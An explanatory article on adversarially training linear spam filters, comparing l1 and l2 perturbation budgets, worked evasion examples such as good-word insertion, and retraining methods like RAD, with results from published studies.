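# Adversarial training of spam filters under l1 and l2 limits, and how the norm changes which features they use

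## How a spam filter scores a message and how spammers get past it

Adversarial training aims to harden a spam filter against senders who rewrite their messages to get through. The filter's operator generates altered copies of known spam that the current filter would pass, or nearly pass, and trains the filter on them, still labeled as spam. The alterations need a limit, because unlimited changes could turn an advertisement into a harmless letter. Researchers usually cap the total size of the changes at a perturbation budget, ε, and measure that size with a norm, a rule for combining all the changes to a message into one number. An l1 budget models a spammer who changes a few words a lot, while an l2 budget models one who changes many features a little.

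### The linear filter

A filter first turns a message into a list of numbers, the feature vector x. In the simplest scheme, each feature stands for one word and equals 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The number of features varies widely. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses the 200 most informative words from the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of about 75,000 emails, two thirds of them spam. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses just under 290,000 features from Hotmail messages, including some from the headers.

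Other collections, such as Spambase (1999), record how often a word occurs. Spambase holds 1,813 spam messages and 2,788 legitimate ones, usually called ham. According to Vakanski's *AML in Cybersecurity* (2023), its features include the frequencies of certain words and characters and the average length of unbroken runs of capital letters. A frequency can change by a small amount, whereas a feature that records only whether a word is present can only flip between 0 and 1.

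A linear filter holds one weight for each of its d features and a constant called the bias, b. It computes the score

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and blocks the message as spam (class +1) if the score is above zero. Otherwise it delivers the message as ham (class −1). Some descriptions leave out the bias and compare w·x with a threshold T, which comes to the same thing with b = −T.

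Several methods produce filters of this form and differ only in how they set the weights. Naive Bayes, for years the standard spam filter, treats words as independent and sets each word's weight to the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in ham. A word ten times as common in spam as in ham gets a weight of about 2.3, and a word equally common in both gets zero. Logistic regression, which older spam papers call maximum entropy, sets all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also fits the boundary between the classes directly.

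### Adding words and disguising words

Vakanski uses an example from Daniel Lowd in which a filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" 1.5, with a threshold of 1.0. The message "Cheap mortgage now!!!" totals 2.5, so g(x), the total minus the threshold, is 1.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then appends "Eugene" and "Oregon", which have weights of −1.0 each. The total falls to 0.5 and g(x) to −0.5, so the filter lets the message through with its sales pitch unchanged.

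This is good-word insertion. It changes the entries for ham-like words in the feature vector from 0 to 1, and each one adds a negative weight to the score. Word disguise removes positive weights instead. If the spammer writes "che@p" for "cheap", the entry for "cheap" drops from 1 to 0 and its positive weight disappears from the sum. The new spelling usually adds nothing to the score at first, because the filter has no feature for it. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters, for instance, had features only for tokens that had occurred at least ten times in training. Disguising "mortgage" in the example takes 1.5 off the score and leaves the message exactly on the boundary, so adding a single ham word gets it past the filter.

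Spammers can insert ham words at the bottom of the message, where few readers look, but heavily disguising spam words makes the pitch itself hard to read. If the filter measures each word's frequency as a share of the message's length, one inserted paragraph of ham words raises the frequency of those words and lowers that of every spam word.

Both tricks are evasion attacks, which change a message after the filter has been trained. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training data so that the filter learns the wrong weights.

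### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose a spammer changes three features by 3, −4 and 0. The l1 norm of this change is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4. For presence features, the l1 norm is the number of words the spammer has added or removed. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes this count as a typical measure of the attacker's effort.

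An attack under an l1 budget is called a sparse attack because it concentrates its change on a few features, and an attack under an l2 budget is called a dense attack. The same three norms also measure the weight vector w. Each norm on the attack has a dual norm on the weights, which determines how far a given budget can move the score.

### Training a filter and judging it

Training searches for the weights and bias that make a total loss small. With y for the true class, the product y·g(x) is positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong, and the usual losses depend on that product alone:

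- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·g(x))
- logistic loss: ln(1 + exp(−y·g(x)))

SVMs use the hinge loss, which is zero once a message is classified correctly with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. The logistic loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For the mortgage message (y = +1, score 1.5), the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.20. Adding the two ham words lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the losses to 1.5 and about 0.97. Adversarial training tries to reduce the robust loss, which is the loss on the worst version of a message that the budget permits.

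Most training procedures add a regulariser, a penalty on the size of the weights, to keep the filter from fitting chance patterns in its training mail. The standard SVM penalises the squared l2 norm of w. An l1 regulariser gives sparse weights, many of them exactly zero, while an l-infinity regulariser penalises the largest absolute weight and tends to give even weights, which are similar in absolute size. The norm in a regulariser's name is the norm of the weights, so an l1 regulariser is different from an l1 attack, and nothing so far implies that the two belong together.

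The simplest measure of a filter is clean accuracy, the share of correct decisions on messages nobody has altered to evade it. Clean accuracy can mislead, because a filter that blocked every message in the TREC 2007 mail would still score 67%. Researchers therefore measure separately the true positive rate, the share of spam the filter blocks, and the false positive rate, the share of ham it blocks. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so a filter can look hardened merely because it blocks more mail of both kinds. A fair comparison sets every filter to the same false positive rate and then compares true positive rates. Lowd and Meek chose 10%, which is high for a working mail service, partly because some of their users had mislabelled messages.

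The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random ham message. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A filter that loses half the ham would be unusable, so Demontis and colleagues count only the area up to a 10% false positive rate.

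### From a game to a heuristic

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began the formal study of the problem by treating filtering as a game. The spammer incurs a penalty for each feature changed and earns a reward for each spam delivered. Against a naive Bayes filter, the spammer's best move is the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total penalty, provided that penalty is less than the reward. The filter's best response is to add up, for each message that arrives, the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it.

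The test used Ling-Spam, a mailing-list archive with 2,412 ham messages and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 under the same attack and blocked no ham. Replacing words with synonyms was less effective against naive Bayes, which missed 408 spam messages, but more effective against the adversary-aware filter, which missed 164.

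These results rest on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the naive Bayes model exactly, and the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt. The aware filter is also built on the assumption that a spammer who can profitably camouflage a message will do so. Under the paper's formula, such a message therefore gets a spam probability of zero and passes if it is sent without camouflage. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for several rounds, it never settled. Words that worked as camouflage in one round became suspicious in the next, spammers dropped them, and they became useful again.

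Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer has full knowledge of the filter and asked how many words a spammer would have to add in practice. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic one on 500,000 Hotmail messages, then rescaled the weights so that adding any set of words whose weights summed to −1 would get the median blocked spam past the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and a list built by querying the filter worked best. To build that list, the spammer finds a message the filter only just blocks, adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and notes which ones get it delivered. A longer search ranks those words by how much they help a message get through.

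| How the spammer picks the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best word-frequency list, no queries | 112 | 149 |
| First ham words found by queries | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Strongest ham words found by queries | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Attacks are measured by the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam delivered. On clean mail, the logistic filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but a spammer with query access could beat it with nine words. This was possible because its strongest ham feature had a rescaled weight of −0.63, so that one feature provided nearly two thirds of the score change needed to disguise a typical spam. The strongest in naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13. When Lowd and Meek retrained the logistic filter with a tenfold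 tighter prior on the weights, in effect a stronger l2 regulariser, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, although naive Bayes remained harder to beat. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining, which brought both filters back to about their original performance in a preliminary test on attacked mail.

Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), explains from the attacker's side why large weights are dangerous. It measures an attack by multiplying the absolute change in each feature by a penalty for that feature and adding up the results, which is a weighted l1 norm. If the features can take any value, the attack with the smallest total penalty that gets past a linear filter changes only the feature with the largest ratio of absolute weight to penalty, because changing that feature lowers the score most per unit of penalty. A spammer who doesn't know the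 weights can estimate them closely with a manageable number of queries.

If a filter's weak point is one heavy weight, an obvious remedy is to avoid heavy weights. Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already warned against giving too much weight to any single input, with failing sensors and shifting data in mind as well. Kolcz and Teo (2009) presented the idea at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. They proposed keeping the weights as even as possible, so that a spammer has to change more features to get the same drop in score. One measure of evenness, used by Demontis and colleagues, is the ratio ‖w‖₁ / (d·‖w‖∞), which is 1 when all weights have the same absolute size and 1/d when only one is nonzero. The four weights in the mortgage example give 4.5 / (4 × 1.5) = 0.75.

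Later experiments supported the idea, at least for attacks that change whole words. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) compared filters on TREC 2007 mail, using 1,000 word features. The filters performed about equally well before any attack. Two of them had more uniform weights than the standard SVM, and the spammer had to change more words to lower their scores substantially.

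Still, evening out the weights was a rule of thumb, and Demontis and colleagues point out that nobody had a clear account of when it should work. The rule assumes a spammer who can change only a few words and so targets those with the largest weights. A spammer who can slightly change the frequencies of hundreds of words has less need to target heavily weighted ones. Adversarial training has to assume one kind of spammer or the other, because the attacks it generates stay within whatever limit the operator has set. The question is how the choice of norm for that limit changes the trained filter's weights and the messages it misclassifies.

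## Choosing the attack budget: a few large changes or many small ones

A spammer who starts from a message x looks for a version x′ that the filter scores as low as possible and that still works as spam. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, state this as an optimisation problem:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between the two feature vectors, and ε is the perturbation budget. Biggio and colleagues assume that the spammer uses the whole budget to push the score down, because a message that only just crosses the boundary is caught if the operator lowers the threshold slightly, and a spammer with only an approximate copy of the filter may misjudge where the boundary lies. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that brings the score below zero when they estimate how hard a filter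 is to evade. Adversarial training needs the fixed-budget version, because the robust loss on a spam message depends on the lowest score the budget permits.

The choice of d depends on what the operator believes about the spammer. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words changed, because a message loses its meaning if the spammer changes too many.

### The best attack on a linear filter

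Write the change as δ = x′ − x. For a linear filter,

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ

The spammer cannot affect g(x), so the task is to make w·δ as negative as the budget allows.

Under an l1 limit, the |δᵢ| sum to at most ε, so w·δ ≥ −Σ|wᵢ||δᵢ| ≥ −ε‖w‖∞. The spammer reaches this lower bound by putting the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. This matches Lowd and Meek's result for when every feature carries the same penalty.

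Under an l2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the spammer can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₂. The spammer reaches this maximum only by moving in the direction opposite to w, so every feature changes in proportion to its weight. Spreading the change across features works better than concentrating it because the l2 norm adds up squares. Increasing the change to one feature from 0 to 0.1 uses 0.01 of the squared budget, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 uses 0.19. Once the spammer has changed a heavily weighted feature enough, a small change to a feature with a smaller weight lowers the score more for the same share of the budget.

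Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give these solutions, along with the one for l-infinity, as the steps that attacks on image classifiers take:

| Limit on the change | Best change for the spammer | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | −ε·sign(wⱼ) on the heaviest feature j, 0 elsewhere | ε‖w‖∞ |
| l2 | −ε·w/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ |
| l-infinity | −ε·sign(wᵢ) on every feature | ε‖w‖₁ |

In each row, the attack lowers the score by ε times the dual norm of the weights, so training against different attacks keeps different weights small.

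Suppose a filter has four word features with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2.5. A spam message that contains all four words scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. With an l1 budget of 1, the spammer's best change is to remove the first word, which lowers the score to 0.5, so the filter still blocks the message. With an l2 budget of 1, the best change is about (−0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29), which lowers the score by √12, or about 3.46, to about 0.04.

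The dense attack looks stronger because the two budgets are not comparable. Its four changes add up to 1.73, well over the l1 budget of 1. If the spammer scales them down until they add up to 1, the score falls by only 2, to 1.5. An l2 budget of ε permits every change that an l1 budget of ε permits and many more, so using the same ε for both always favours the dense attack. Image researchers therefore use very different values for each norm. Croce and Hein set ε at 12 for l1 attacks on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and give 0.5 as the standard value for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity.

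The dense attack in this example also produces a feature vector that no real message can have, roughly (0.13, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71), because each word is either present or absent. The nearest real message is (0, 1, 1, 1), which lacks the first word and scores 0.5. To evade the filter by deleting whole words, the spammer has to remove the first word and any one of the others, which brings the score to −0.5.

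### Bounded, Boolean and one-way features

The l1 formula can also produce impossible messages. With a budget of 2, it would set the first feature to −1 and the score to −2.5, but a word cannot occur fewer than zero times. Croce and Hein work out the best l1 attack when every feature has to stay between 0 and 1. The attacker changes features in order of absolute weight, starting with the largest. A spammer moves each feature down to 0 if its weight is positive and up to 1 if it is negative, until the budget runs out. The last feature may move only part of the way.

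In the four-word example, a budget of 1.5 removes the first word and half of the second, which brings the score to zero. Without bounds on the features, about 1.17 would be enough. A sparse attack on bounded features therefore changes more of them as the budget grows. For inputs whose values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein prove that the best step changes at least about 1.5ε features on average, and they calculate more than 2ε for realistic budgets. With ε = 12, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image.

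Presence features make the problem simpler because each one starts at 0 or 1 and allows at most one useful change, a full flip. If the l1 budget is a whole number, the procedure never leaves a feature partly changed, and its result is the best set of word edits of that size. With a budget of 2, it deletes the first word and one other and reaches −0.5. Zhang and colleagues run attacks of this kind on TREC 2007 mail, raising the budget from 0 to 20 words and recording how quickly the filter's performance falls. The number of edits depends on which words are in the filter's vocabulary. Disguising a word usually counts as one edit, but replacing it with a synonym that is also in the vocabulary counts as two, because one feature falls to 0 and another rises to 1.

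If the attack generator can only flip features between 0 and 1, every l2 limit is equivalent to some l1 limit. Flipping k features gives a change with l1 norm k and l2 norm √k, so an l2 limit of 2 permits the same messages as an l1 limit of 4. The choice of norm matters only when features can take values in between, or when the generator treats them as though they could. Generators often do this because fractional changes are easier to compute, and the filter then trains on feature vectors that no message could produce.

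An attacker can change some features in only one direction. Biggio and colleagues handle this by requiring that the new value be no lower than the old one. Demontis and colleagues apply such a rule to malicious PDF files, which they represent by counts of certain keywords. Removing a keyword can break the file, but adding more is easy, so the best attack is to insert one helpful keyword as many times as possible. The file format doesn't limit these insertions, so Demontis and colleagues cap each count at the highest value in the training data.

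The same rule applies to a spammer who only appends text. Suppose the four-word filter also has features for two ham words, with weights of −2 each, and neither word is in the message. The spammer must add both to reach −0.5. The weights of the spam words affect only the starting score, because the spammer won't remove any of them. Overall evenness is therefore a poor guide to security against one-way attacks. In the PDF test, one of the filters that Demontis and colleagues trained was more secure than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. They attribute this to the evenness measure, which assumes that an attacker can both increase and decrease feature values.

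### Matching the limit to the features

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing between l1 and l2 based on which kind of change is more convenient for the attacker. For the words of a message, that usually means l1, because each edit makes the message less readable or takes the spammer effort.

With pictures, by contrast, a sender who wants the image to look normal has good reason to make many small changes rather than a few large ones. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this by altering an image of a handwritten 9 until a linear filter classifies it as an 8. Each image has 784 pixels. Their l1 budget of 2,000 grey levels is enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white, which leaves conspicuous specks. Their l2 budget of 250 comes to about nine grey levels per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly, and the result looks slightly blurred.

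Spammers have evaded text filters by putting the whole advertisement inside an image. According to Phung and Stamp (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, operators responded with software that reads the text in images, and spammers then added faint random patterns to the background to confuse it. These patterns changed many pixels slightly, but nobody had calculated them to defeat a particular filter. Newer filters use a neural network to judge the image directly. Phung and Stamp attacked four of these, made by training two network designs on each of two collections of spam and ordinary images. They knew of no spammer who had used calculated perturbations yet, but expected some to start soon.

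One of Phung and Stamp's attacks was a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that the spammer adds to every image. It cut the accuracy of one filter to 8.4% but left another at 98.7%. The average l2 distance from the original images was about 9,400 in the first case and 11,500 in the second, so the larger change did almost no damage. Across all four attacks and four filters, the distances stayed between about 9,000 and 11,500 while accuracy ranged from 8.4% to 98.8%. This may be partly because Phung and Stamp computed the changes on separate, larger versions of the filters, and not every change carried over. They also generated the universal perturbation under an l-infinity limit and used l2 only to report its size. Their results support a limit that spreads changes over many pixels, but they aren't evidence for l2 over other such limits.

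An l2 limit can also suit continuous statistics about a message or its sender, such as average sentence length or the number of messages sent per day, if the spammer can easily make small adjustments to many of them. Word frequencies fall between the two cases. Appending ham words lowers the frequency of every spam word in proportion to that frequency, whereas the best l2 attack changes each frequency in proportion to its weight. Embeddings, the lists of numbers with which neural filters represent words, pose a similar problem. A synonym may shift all the numbers a little, as in a dense attack, but the spammer can choose only among real words, and some edits don't fit any norm well.

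### How scaling changes the budget

The l1 and l2 norms depend on the units used for each feature. Suppose the four-word filter records the second word as 0.1 when it is present, and its weight rises from 1 to 10. Every message gets the same score as before, and a spammer still has to delete two words to evade the filter. But with an l1 budget of 1, the best attack now uses 0.1 to remove the second word and the other 0.9 to reduce the first. This lowers the score by 1 + 2.7, to −0.2 instead of 0.5. An l2 budget of 1 lowers it to about −0.8 instead of 0.04. The change of units therefore lets both attacks succeed without changing the filter's decisions or the spammer's abilities.

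Multiplying a feature by s divides its weight by s and makes each change to it count s times as much toward the budget. The choice of units therefore determines how much of the budget a change to each feature uses, much like the penalties in Lowd and Meek's weighted l1 cost.

Many programs standardise their features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For presence features, this means that changing a rare word uses more of the budget than changing a common one. A word that occurs in half of all messages has a standard deviation of 0.5, so adding or deleting it uses 2 units of an l1 budget. A word that occurs in 1% of messages has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the same edit uses about 10 units. An l1 budget of 2, which permits two edits when features are left at 0 and 1, now permits one edit to the common word or a fifth of an edit to the rare one. An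 operator who wants the budget to count words should leave presence features at 0 and 1, or convert the limit back into those units.

### Shaping the budget to the data

If the operator is choosing a price for each feature anyway, the data might help to set it. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

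‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the change before the norm measures it. They illustrate the purpose with points in two dimensions. A circle of radius 0.5 around each point leaves room for more protection in the vertical direction, but circles of radius 0.8 make the two classes overlap horizontally. An ellipse with a horizontal radius of 0.5 and a vertical radius of 0.8 uses the vertical room without causing the overlap.

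In the simplest version, Ω is diagonal, with one number for each feature. Erdemir and colleagues set that number in inverse proportion to the feature's importance, so that important features may change more. One variant measures importance by the feature's correlation with the label, so a feature with a correlation of 0.5 may change five times as much as one with a correlation of 0.1. Another variant uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the network's output.

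The other two variants measure the change δ by its Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 4.47. The ordinary l2 norm is 1.41 in both cases. A Mahalanobis limit therefore allows larger changes when they follow patterns already in the data. One variant calculates Σ from all the training data and the other from legitimate examples only.

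The spam test used Twitter accounts rather than email, with 33,083 accounts for training and 8,271 for testing. Each account had 31 numerical features, such as its number of followers, its messages per day and the share of its contacts who followed it back. Erdemir and colleagues trained a small neural network in the ordinary way, then with a uniform l2 limit, and then with each of the four shaped limits, altering only spam accounts. They adjusted ε so that the average l2 size of the changes was about the same for every method.

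To test the networks, they used an attack that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near each spam account and uses it to lower the account's spam score. The attack's l2 limit was half the average distance between a spam account and the nearest legitimate one. Ordinary training gave 94.6% clean accuracy but caught only 17.5% of the altered spam accounts. The hardened networks did much better (ranges cover the four shaped variants):

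| Average l2 change in training | Clean accuracy, uniform | Clean accuracy, shaped | Attacked spam caught, uniform | Attacked spam caught, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 93.9–94.0% | 34.4% | 35.3–38.3% |
| 0.3 | 92.6% | 91.8–92.0% | 58.3% | 65.0–69.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 90.9–91.2% | 82.8% | 85.3–87.3% |
| 0.7 | 91.1% | 90.5–90.6% | 89.6% | 89.1–90.7% |
| 1.0 | 90.5% | 89.7–89.9% | 87.3% | 91.4–93.3% |

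Most of the gain comes from adversarial training itself. At size 0.5, training with the uniform limit adds 65 percentage points to the share of attacked spam caught, and shaping the limit adds another 2.5 to 4.5. Erdemir and colleagues report that the shaped limits did better at every size, but their figures for 0.7 don't quite support this. The variant based on legitimate accounts caught 89.1%, half a point less than the uniform limit, and the other Mahalanobis variant caught only 0.2 points more than the uniform limit, which is within the reported variation between runs.

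The effect on accuracy for unaltered accounts (clean accuracy) is also uncertain. From 0.3 upwards, clean accuracy is up to 0.8 points lower with the shaped limits than with the uniform one. In a second experiment on the same data, the order is reversed. With changes of average size 1, clean accuracy is 87.6% with the shaped limit based on legitimate accounts and 86.5% with the uniform limit, both lower than in the first experiment.

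That second experiment used standard attacks designed without knowledge of the shaped limits, and the differences were larger. At size 1, the shaped network caught 88.8% of the accounts altered by DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest l2 change, while the uniform network caught 53.2%. For JSMA, which changes a few features at a time, the figures were 72.9% and 52.9%.

Some of the shaped network's advantage probably comes from larger changes in training. Two methods can make changes of the same average size while one makes much bigger changes to some accounts. Erdemir and colleagues tested a version that had to satisfy both the shaped and uniform limits. With training changes of average size 0.3 and a uniform l2 attack of size 0.5, the uniform network caught 30.5% of the altered accounts, the shaped one 61.8% and the combined version 47.9%. Holding every change within the uniform limit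 removed almost half of the shaped network's lead over the uniform one.

All the limits in these experiments were forms of l2, so the results don't show whether l1 would have worked better. The features were also treated as continuous, although 14 of the 31 were whole numbers. Shaping the limit by importance causes another problem for email. A word like "mortgage" may be closely correlated with spam and so get a large allowance, yet a spammer who sells mortgages can hardly do without it. If the allowance were based on how hard each word is for the spammer to give up, it would be smaller for that word.

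Knowing what attackers can change helped more in the same paper's tests on Windows malware. Those attacks added bytes to real files without altering what the programs did, which affected only three groups of features. When Erdemir and colleagues restricted the training changes to those groups, the network caught 95.8% of the attacked files at the largest budget. It caught 88.4% with the uniform limit and between 88.6% and 89.7% with the four data-based limits. Accuracy on unmodified files was almost the same with the restriction (95.7%) as with the uniform limit (95.6%). The comparison favors the restriction because they designed it with these attacks in mind, but email operators also have some of this knowledge. For example, the sender cannot alter the headers that the receiving server writes, so the attack generator can leave those features unchanged.

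## Generating evasion messages and training on them

After choosing a norm and a budget, the operator trains a filter and then searches, for each spam message in the training set, for the permitted change that best evades it. The operator adds the altered messages that evade the filter to the training set, retrains, and repeats the process. The altered messages keep the label "spam" because the sender is still advertising the same thing.

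```
copies ← empty set
repeat
    filter ← train(ham, original spam + copies)
    new ← empty set
    for each original spam message x:
        x' ← attack(x, filter, norm, ε)
        if the filter passes x' and x' is not in copies:
            add x' to new
    add new to copies, with the label "spam"
until new is empty or the round limit is reached
return train(ham, original spam + copies)
```

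In each round, the attack starts from the original message. If it started from the previous round's copy, the changes would add up and exceed the budget.

The four-word filter shows why one round may not be enough. Its weights are (3, 1, 1, 1), its bias is −2.5, and the spammer may delete two of the four words in the message. Deleting the first and second leaves a score of −0.5, so the message gets through. If the operator adds this copy to the training set and retraining raises the third and fourth weights to 1.3, the copy scores 0.1 and is blocked. But the spammer can delete the first and third words instead, which gives a score of −0.2. After a second round, the second weight also rises to 1.3. Any two remaining words now give a score of at least 0.1, so the attack fails and the loop stops.

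This works only if the operator keeps the first copy. Without it, the second round could produce the weights (3, 1.3, 1, 1.3), which block the second copy but let the first one through again.

### Searching for the altered message

Against a linear filter, the attack step is a short calculation. A neural network or an SVM with a curved boundary has no such formula, so the operator has to search. Zhang and colleagues do this with gradients. The gradient of the score, ∇g, lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases, and for a linear filter it is simply w. Their search looks for the smallest change that gets a message through, with c(x′, x) measuring the size of the change and t setting the length of each step:

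1. If the filter still blocks x′, move toward the boundary: x′ ← x′ − t∇g(x′).
2. If the filter passes x′, move back toward the original message: x′ ← x′ − t∇c(x′, x).
3. If a feature has left its permitted range, move x′ to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat until the size of the change settles or the search reaches its step limit, and keep the closest version that gets through.

The norm determines ∇c in step 2. For the squared l2 norm, ∇c is 2(x′ − x), so each step back reduces every change by the same proportion. For the l1 norm, ∇c is the sign of each change, so each step back reduces every change by the same amount.

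With t = 0.1, three steps toward the boundary change the four-word message by (−0.9, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3) and bring its score to −0.1. An l2 step back then reduces the changes to (−0.72, −0.24, −0.24, −0.24), while an l1 step reduces them to (−0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). Repeated l1 steps would remove the three small changes but leave most of the large one, which is how the search finds a sparse attack.

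A nonlinear filter can have flat regions where the score hardly changes. A search gets stuck if it enters one while the filter is still blocking the message. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the search twice, once from the spam message and once from the closest message that the filter classifies as ham, and keep the better result. The second run starts with a message that already passes the filter and moves back toward the spam message.

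Presence features are either 0 or 1, so the search can't change them in small steps, and trying every combination of word edits would take too long. Instead, it picks the words with the largest absolute gradients, tries flipping each one in the direction that should lower the spam score, and keeps the flip that lowers it most. The gradient ranks the words correctly for a linear filter, but it is only a guide for a neural network, because the slope at 0 may be a poor predictor of the score at 1.

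Adversarial training requires an attack with a fixed budget, so Zhang and colleagues swap the objective and the constraint. The norm then determines which changes the search may make and how it moves back toward the original message.

### How often to attack and retrain

The operator can generate evasion messages and retrain on them once, repeat the process until the attacks fail, or recompute the attack at every weight update. The last option is min-max training, in which the attack maximises the loss and the update reduces it.

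| Version | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One round of added copies | None against attacks on the retrained filter | Two training runs and one attack per spam message |
| Repeated rounds, keeping all copies | If the loop stops by itself, the training loss is at least as high as the loss under attack | A full training run and one attack per spam message in every round |
| Min-max training | For a linear filter with a convex loss and suitable steps, the robust loss approaches its minimum | One attack per spam message on every pass through the data |

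Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, judge that adding synthetic attacks and retraining once gives no significant robustness. The reason can be seen in the four-word filter, where the copies come from attacks on a version that the operator has since replaced.

The theory for repeated rounds comes from Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. They call their loop RAD. It works with any training method and any attack model, which they treat as a function O that takes a filter and a spam message and returns the altered message. They define the adversarial risk L_A(w) as the loss on the ham, plus the loss on each spam message after O has altered it, plus a regulariser. L_N(w) is the ordinary training loss on the original mail and all the accumulated copies, with the same regulariser.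 If the loop stops because O produces nothing new, then

min L_A ≤ L_N(w) for every w.

The proof uses the fact that, when the loop stops, the training set includes O's answer to the final filter for every spam message. The training loss therefore includes the filter's loss on each of those answers, plus other losses that cannot be negative, so the final filter's adversarial risk is no higher than its training loss. This means a low training loss guarantees a low loss under attack, at least on the training messages. The loss under attack can still be low when the training loss is high, because L_N adds up the losses on all the copies of a message, while the spammer sends only one.

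The result requires the loop to finish, which is certain only when O can return a finite number of messages, as with presence features. O also has to return a single answer, the best attack available to the spammer. Finding that attack is NP-hard in many models, so no known method is fast in every case. The operator may only add copies, and Li and Vorobeychik warn that the guarantee fails if the operator replaces originals with altered copies or reweights the copies to restore the balance between spam and ham.

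RAD's attack search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time and can stop at a weak attack, so Li and colleagues restart it from several random points. They extend the bound to this imperfect search by adding a term that grows with the number of spam messages and the chance that the search misses the best attack. In their tests, that chance fell quickly as they added restarts.

At each update, min-max training finds the worst permitted version of each current spam message instead of storing old copies. The operator holds these versions fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) justifies this with Danskin's theorem. If the worst version is unique, the gradient of the robust loss is the ordinary gradient at that version, so the operator can ignore the attack's dependence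 on the weights.

Charles and colleagues compare refitting with gradient updates for linear filters under l2 attacks. They assume that some filter separates the two classes with a margin γ larger than the budget, where the margin is the l2 distance from the boundary to the nearest training message. Suppose each round of refitting may return any filter that correctly classifies all the originals and copies so far. They construct a case with only two training messages in which the margin can still be as small as m after

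½ exp(c(d − 1)m² / (γ + m)²)

rounds, where d is the number of features and c is a constant. This number grows exponentially with d. Gradient updates on fresh attacks reach a margin at least as large as the budget ε in a number of steps that is only polynomial in 1/(γ − ε).

The slow case is not a strong argument against RAD, because it depends on a training method that accepts any separating filter, however small its margin. A standard SVM already favours a large l2 margin, and RAD's training loss includes a regulariser.

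### RAD on the Enron emails

Li and colleagues tested RAD on email from the Enron corpus, using the relative frequencies of 2,000 words as features. They hardened logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers. The simulated spammer minimised the filter's score plus a penalty, exp(λ√(‖δ‖₂² + 1)), instead of working within a fixed budget. Here δ is the change to the message, and a larger λ penalises changes more heavily. If the altered message still didn't get through, the spammer sent the original.

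The paper presents its results as graphs, without a table of scores. When the penalty for changing a message was small, the attacks badly damaged the ordinary filters, especially the two linear ones. The RAD filters' accuracy, precision and recall stayed high and almost constant at every λ. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall is the true positive rate. Li and colleagues tested clean accuracy on images of handwritten digits, not on the Enron mail, and found that retraining never made it significantly worse and sometimes improved it. The loop usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds.

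They also compared RAD with a program that searches directly for the filter with the lowest adversarial risk. RAD did nearly as well and ran much faster, but the comparison used only 30 presence features because the exact program couldn't handle many more.

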